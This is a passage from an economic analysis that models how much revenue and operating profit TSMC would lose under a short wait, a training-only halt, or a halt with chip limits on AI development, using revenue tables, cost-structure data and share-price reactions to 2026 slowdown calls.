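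TSMC might also have to lower its prices. In August 2025 Wei told Apple to expect its largest price increase in years, according to Culpium's sources, and Apple accepted. Apple had little choice while Nvidia and others were competing for the same wafers. If the N3 factories were partly empty, Apple could ask TSMC to reverse some of that increase.

A discount could easily reduce TSMC's revenue. If premium phones use 55,000 wafers a month and a 10% discount persuades their designers to buy 5,500 more, TSMC sells 10% more wafers but gets 1% less revenue from them (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). TSMC would do better to offer the lower price only on additional wafers, or only on N3. Large customers would probably press for the same terms on everything they buy, so TSMC might prefer to leave some machines idle.

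## How far would revenue and profit fall under each kind of halt?

A short wait would probably cost TSMC less than 1% of a year's revenue. A training-only halt would cost about 6% if inference kept growing quickly, and a halt with chip limits would cost between about a tenth and a third. Operating profit would fall by about one and a half times as large a percentage, because TSMC would still have to pay for factories it wasn't using. TSMC has not published an estimate, so these figures are calculations from the inputs in the earlier sections.

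### A simple model

The calculation multiplies four numbers:

yearly loss = *R* × *a* × *f* × (1 − *r*)

- *R* is TSMC's revenue for the year, about US$176 billion in 2026.
- *a* is the share of that revenue that comes from AI accelerators, including their packaging. It is most likely between a quarter and a third, so the middle value is 0.30.
- *f* is the fraction of accelerator orders that TSMC loses in the first year, after other accelerator buyers in the queue have taken what they want.
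- *r* is the refill rate, the fraction of the lost revenue that TSMC replaces by selling the freed capacity for other products.

The queue for accelerators affects *f* but not *r*. If a cloud company takes over a laboratory's order, TSMC still sells an accelerator, so it has no idle capacity to refill. Including that sale in *r* as well would count it twice.

Because *a* is meant to include packaging, adding the US$19–23 billion that TSMC expects from packaging in 2026 to the loss would count it twice. But Wei never said whether his accelerator figure includes packaging. If it doesn't, *a* should be about 8 percentage points higher, assuming AI chips account for US$14 billion of the packaging revenue. Including cancelled networking chips and server CPUs would also raise *a*. The high value, 0.39, is large enough to cover either correction, but not both in full.

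TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) divide revenue into wafers and "Others", which includes packaging and made up 15% of the total. If that share holds for the full year, packaging could bring in at most about US$27 billion in 2026.

For a training-only halt, *f* depends mainly on how fast inference grows. If inference doubled in a year, accelerator purchases would be 27% lower than without the halt with the queue's support, and 48% lower without it. The middle value of *f* is 0.4. If inference grew only 1.5-fold, purchases would be 70% lower even with the queue.

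The refill rate depends on extra sales of chips for server CPUs, phones and PCs. With *a* at 0.30 and *f* at 0.4, customers would withdraw US$21 billion of orders. TSMC's HPC chips other than accelerators bring in about US$64 billion, so if sales of those chips were a tenth higher than planned, they would replace about 30% of the withdrawn orders. Phones and PCs might replace another 7–26%, for a total of 37–56%. The middle case uses a refill rate of 0.5, which is slightly generous.

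These customers can use only a limited number of wafers a year, however many become free. Replacement sales are therefore closer to a fixed amount of money than to a fixed percentage, so *r* falls as *f* rises. In the training-only and chip-limit cases below, replacement sales come to US$7–11 billion.

### What would each halt cost?

| Case | *a* | *f* | *r* | Yearly loss | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
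| Short wait | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.5 | US$1.3bn | 1% |
| Training-only halt, low | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.6 | US$4.8bn | 3% |
| Training-only halt, middle | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.5 | US$10.6bn | 6% |
| Training-only halt, high | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.2 | US$32.5bn | 18% |
| Halt with chip limits, low | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 | US$15.4bn | 9% |
| Halt with chip limits, middle | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.15 | US$40.4bn | 23% |
| Halt with chip limits, high | 0.39 | 1 | 0.1 | US$61.8bn | 35% |

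The figure for a short wait errs on the high side, because customers would probably withdraw nothing. For *f* to reach 0.05, laboratories would have to cancel about a sixth of the chips they wanted for frontier R&D.

A training-only halt might also cost TSMC nothing, since *f* would be zero if inference grew 2.5-fold and the queue was real. In the high case, inference still grows by half, so the loss doesn't depend on a collapse in AI use.

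With chip limits, the loss depends mostly on what the rules permit. In the low case, TSMC can still make half as many accelerators as before. In the middle case, which resembles the MIRI draft, it keeps a tenth of its accelerator orders. In the high case, the rules ban all new AI chips. Replacement sales would be smaller under strict limits, since demand for server CPUs would eventually weaken too.

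### How much of the loss is packaging?

The next table divides the loss between wafers and packaging. It assumes that US$14 billion of the US$53 billion in accelerator revenue comes from packaging, and that TSMC could replace 10% of its lost packaging revenue, or 5% under chip limits. It also assumes that all other replacement sales are wafers.

| Case | Wafer orders withdrawn | Packaging orders withdrawn | Wafer loss after refilling | Packaging loss after refilling |
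|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short wait | US$1.9bn | US$0.7bn | US$0.7bn | US$0.6bn |
| Training-only halt, middle | US$15.5bn | US$5.6bn | US$5.5bn | US$5.0bn |
| Halt with chip limits, middle | US$34.9bn | US$12.6bn | US$28.4bn | US$12.0bn |

If only training halts, packaging accounts for about a quarter of the withdrawn orders but nearly half of the final loss, because phone and CPU designers can use the freed wafer capacity but mostly don't need CoWoS packaging. Under chip limits, wafers account for most of the loss because far more wafer capacity would be freed than other customers could use.

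The table can also be used to estimate roughly how much factory capacity would sit idle. Leading-edge wafers brought in 55% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. At that share, they would bring in about US$97 billion over the year. If the leading-edge factories were full before the halt, utilisation would fall to about 94% in the training-only case and 71% with chip limits. New factories that opened after the halt began would push it lower.

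### Which input matters most?

Starting from the middle training-only case, the table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of orders withdrawn (*f*) | 0 to 0.7 | US$0 to 18.5bn |
| Refill rate (*r*) | 0.6 to 0.2 | US$8.4bn to 16.9bn |
| AI share (*a*) | 0.25 to 0.39 | US$8.8bn to 13.7bn |

The fraction withdrawn (*f*) matters most, and the table understates its effect by holding the refill rate at 0.5. If replacement sales stayed at US$10.6 billion while *f* rose to 0.7, the loss would be US$26 billion instead of US$18.5 billion. A better forecast of inference growth after a halt would therefore improve the estimate much more than a better figure for TSMC's AI share.

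The loss would probably shrink in the second year if inference kept doubling. With the surplus chips in use, *f* would fall to about 0.24 and customers would withdraw about US$13 billion of orders. Other customers could then take nearly all the freed wafers, leaving a loss of about US$3 billion, most of it in packaging. A permanent limit on chip production would prevent this recovery.

### Would TSMC's sales fall or only grow more slowly?

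Each loss above is the difference between revenue with a halt and revenue without one. TSMC is growing so fast that even a fairly large loss might not bring its revenue below the previous year's.

The midpoint of TSMC's revenue forecast for the last quarter of 2026 is US$53.3 billion. If revenue stayed at that level for the next year without a halt, it would total US$213 billion, 21% more than in 2026. The table applies the same percentage losses to that total.

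| Case | Revenue in the following year | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | US$213bn | +21% |
| Training-only halt, middle | US$200bn | +14% |
| Training-only halt, high | US$174bn | −1% |
| Halt with chip limits, middle | US$164bn | −7% |
| Halt with chip limits, high | US$138bn | −21% |

If revenue would have grown by a fraction *h* without a halt, it falls below the previous year's level only when the halt removes more than *h*/(1 + *h*) of what it would have been. The threshold is 17% for 21% growth and 23% for 30% growth. In the middle training-only case, TSMC could announce record annual revenue during the halt, though investors would notice that it was less than they had expected.

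The dollar losses would also be larger in 2027, when both revenue and the AI share will probably be higher. With revenue of US$213 billion and an AI share of 35%, the middle training-only case would reduce revenue by US$15 billion instead of US$10.6 billion.

If a halt began on 1 January 2027, revenue would not start to fall until April or May, so about two-thirds of the first year's loss would come in 2027 and the rest in 2028.

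### Why does profit fall faster than revenue?

TSMC spreads the cost of a machine over its expected life, which is typically five years in its accounts. The amount recorded each year is called depreciation. A US$100 million machine with a five-year life adds US$20 million a year to TSMC's costs, whether it processes wafers or stands idle.

The cost of each wafer therefore depends on utilisation. For example, a hypothetical factory has fixed costs of US$2.4 billion a year and can make 20,000 wafers a month. Its fixed cost per wafer is US$10,000 at full capacity and about US$13,300 at 75% utilisation.

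TSMC's accounts show how much of its production cost is like this. In the second quarter of 2026, its cost of revenue, which covers making the products but not research or administration, consisted of:

| Cost | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | NT$183.8bn | 45% |
| Employees | NT$77.1bn | 19% |
| Everything else, such as materials and electricity | NT$149.1bn | 36% |

Depreciation doesn't fall with sales, and TSMC would be slow to dismiss trained staff in a halt that might end. The simplest assumption is therefore that only the last row changes with sales. But part of employees' pay is a bonus linked to profit, for which TSMC set aside NT$36 billion in the quarter, so smaller bonuses would cushion the fall in profit a little.

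Recent growth shows the same effect in reverse. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, TSMC's revenue rose 36% while its cost of revenue rose only 6%, partly because of higher utilisation and cost savings.

In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) was 66.4%, according to the call transcript in 张. The next example assumes that TSMC loses 6% of that quarter's revenue, as in the middle training-only case, while its fixed costs stay the same. It uses the second quarter's split between fixed and variable costs.

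| | Actual | With 6% less revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | US$46.7bn | US$43.9bn |
| Variable production costs | US$5.7bn | US$5.4bn |
| Fixed production costs | US$10.0bn | US$10.0bn |
| Gross profit | US$31.0bn | US$28.6bn |
| Research, administration and marketing | US$3.6bn | US$3.6bn |
| Operating profit | US$27.4bn | US$24.9bn |
| Gross margin | 66.4% | 65.0% |

Revenue falls by US$2.8 billion and operating profit by US$2.5 billion, or 9%. TSMC loses about 88 cents of profit for every dollar of lost sales. The same method gives these results for the other cases:

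| Case | Fall in revenue | Fall in operating profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short wait | 1% | 1% | 66% |
| Training-only halt, middle | 6% | 9% | 65% |
| Training-only halt, high | 18% | 28% | 62% |
| Halt with chip limits, middle | 23% | 34% | 60% |
| Halt with chip limits, high | 35% | 53% | 55% |

TSMC would remain very profitable even in the worst case. In January, its management said it could achieve a gross margin of at least 56% through the industry's upturns and downturns. Only the complete ban on AI chips would push the margin below that. For comparison, the gross margin for all of 2025 was 60%.

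The real fall in profit would probably be larger. When TSMC's revenue fell 4.5% in Taiwan dollars in 2023, its operating profit fell about 18%, and its gross margin dropped from 59.6% to 54.4%. TSMC was starting up its N3 factories that year, which raised its costs while its older factories were underused.

A halt in 2027 could come at a similar moment, because TSMC may enter the year with much higher fixed costs. In January 2026 TSMC expected depreciation to rise by a high-teens percentage that year. Depreciation was NT$679.7 billion in 2025, according to TSMC's *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements*, so an 18% rise would take it to about NT$802 billion. But it was only NT$360 billion in the first half of 2026, no more than in the same period of 2025. If the forecast still holds, depreciation will be more than a fifth higher in the second half than in the first.

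TSMC says N2 capacity costs substantially more to build per wafer than N3 capacity, so an idle N2 line is more expensive. Early N2 production also lowers margins while output is small. Factories abroad will reduce gross margin by 3–4 percentage points over the next few years, compared with almost 2 points in 2026, according to the transcript in 张.

Strict chip limits could also reduce profit through write-downs. If TSMC no longer expected some equipment to earn back its recorded value, accounting rules would require it to deduct the loss from profit immediately, even though it would have paid for the machines long before.

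### Which spending could TSMC delay?

TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is US$60–64 billion, up from US$40.9 billion spent in 2025. The company allocates 70–80% of it, or about US$42–51 billion, to advanced process technologies, about 10% to specialty technologies, and the rest to packaging, testing and masks. If TSMC spent the whole budget on equipment with a five-year life, it would add about US$12 billion a year to depreciation, more than half of the 2025 total. The real addition is smaller because buildings last longer, and some older machines become fully depreciated each year, which offsets part of the increase.

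TSMC will have spent most of that money by January. It spent roughly US$41 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which leaves US$19–23 billion for the fourth quarter if it keeps to its budget. It also owed contractors and equipment suppliers NT$291 billion (about US$9 billion) at the end of June.

A halt in early 2027 would therefore affect the 2027 budget first. TSMC has not announced one, though analysts expect it to be larger than the 2026 budget. The easiest projects to delay would be those furthest from completion:

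- TSMC is still assessing sites outside Arizona, including Texas, and could stop at little cost.
- In July it announced another US$100 billion of investment in Arizona, for probably four or more additional factories. Wei declined to give a firm schedule and said it would depend on the market.
- The second factory in Japan could also wait. In January TSMC said its schedule would depend on customers' needs and market conditions.
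- In unfinished packaging plants, TSMC could leave some floors without equipment.

Delaying the factories due to open in 2027 would save less. TSMC has already finished the building for its second Arizona factory and is installing equipment there. It could slow the installation, but it couldn't easily return the machines. It would also have good reason to keep developing A14, its next node, because phone designers want it too, though the treaty behind the halt might restrict such research.

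TSMC has cut spending in a downturn before. In October 2022 it lowered that year's budget from a planned US$40–44 billion to about US$36 billion, partly because demand had weakened and partly because equipment was arriving late.

Cutting the capital budget would save cash long before it helped profit. TSMC would avoid depreciation on machines it didn't buy, but would keep recording it on those already in its factories for up to five years. If TSMC delayed construction for long and a training-only halt ended after a year, it could be short of capacity again.

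TSMC doesn't need to cut spending quickly. It had about US$126 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September, roughly twice its 2026 capital budget. In the third quarter, its operations generated NT$920 billion in cash, and it spent NT$443 billion on capital investment.

However, some of TSMC's cash could go back to customers. At the end of June it held NT$234 billion (about US$7.4 billion) that customers had paid to reserve capacity. TSMC can refund this money if both sides agree, and customers that no longer wanted the capacity might ask for it back.

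### What do analysts and share prices add?

Analysts' reactions to the September 2026 slowdown calls are a poor check on these figures because they dealt with the direction of demand rather than TSMC's revenue. Liu (2026) reports in *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* that chip industry sources expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep rising. Steve Sosnick, chief market analyst at Interactive Brokers, thought a slowdown in AI capital spending would have far-reaching effects on the economy and the stock market, but 樊 quotes no figure from him for any company.

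Both views could be right, since the industry sources were judging a voluntary slowdown, while Sosnick was describing what would follow if spending fell. The model converts any forecast fall in spending into lost TSMC revenue. With *a* at 0.30, each 10% fall in accelerator purchases would remove US$5.3 billion of orders before any refilling.

TSMC's US-listed shares fell 3.52% on 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's call, while the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell nearly 6%, according to 張 (2026), in *科技巨擘籲放緩發展AI！ 美股費半重挫近6%、台積電ADR跌3.52％*. 郑 reported that by the close on 17 September, TSMC's shares were only about 0.7% below their price before the call.

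It would be wrong to read 3.52% as investors' estimate of the damage from a halt. A share price reflects how likely an event is as well as how harmful it would be:

change in price ≈ change in probability × loss of value if it happens

If the whole fall was due to the slowdown calls, and investors thought a halt would destroy 50% of TSMC's value, the fall would mean they considered a halt 7 percentage points more likely than before. If they thought it would destroy 20%, the increase would be almost 18 points. We can't tell from the price alone which is right. Amodei had also called for slower development, not a halt, which he opposed.

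The calls may not have caused the whole fall. On the same day, oil prices rose, the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5%, and market prices implied about a 92% chance of an interest-rate rise that week. Higher rates usually hurt shares whose value depends on profits far in the future. The recovery by 17 September is just as hard to interpret, because bond yields had fallen again and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said the company's chip sales would double in the next year.

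A share price also reflects many years of expected profit, while the model covers only one. If a company is worth 25 times its annual profit, losing 9% of a single year's profit reduces its value by less than 0.4%. In the middle training-only case, investors would barely react if they expected a full recovery, but they would react much more if they thought growth had slowed permanently.

The differences between companies are slightly more informative. ASML, which makes the lithography machines TSMC uses, fell 7.3% on 14 September, about twice as much as TSMC. That fits the accelerator principle, which also applies to chipmakers' purchases of machines, but it also fits the simpler explanation that investors sold the shares that had risen most.

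TSMC's shares also move by a few percent for reasons unrelated to training. They fell 2% on 15 October, the day the company reported better results than analysts expected. Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff*, links the fall to worries about the debts of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing.
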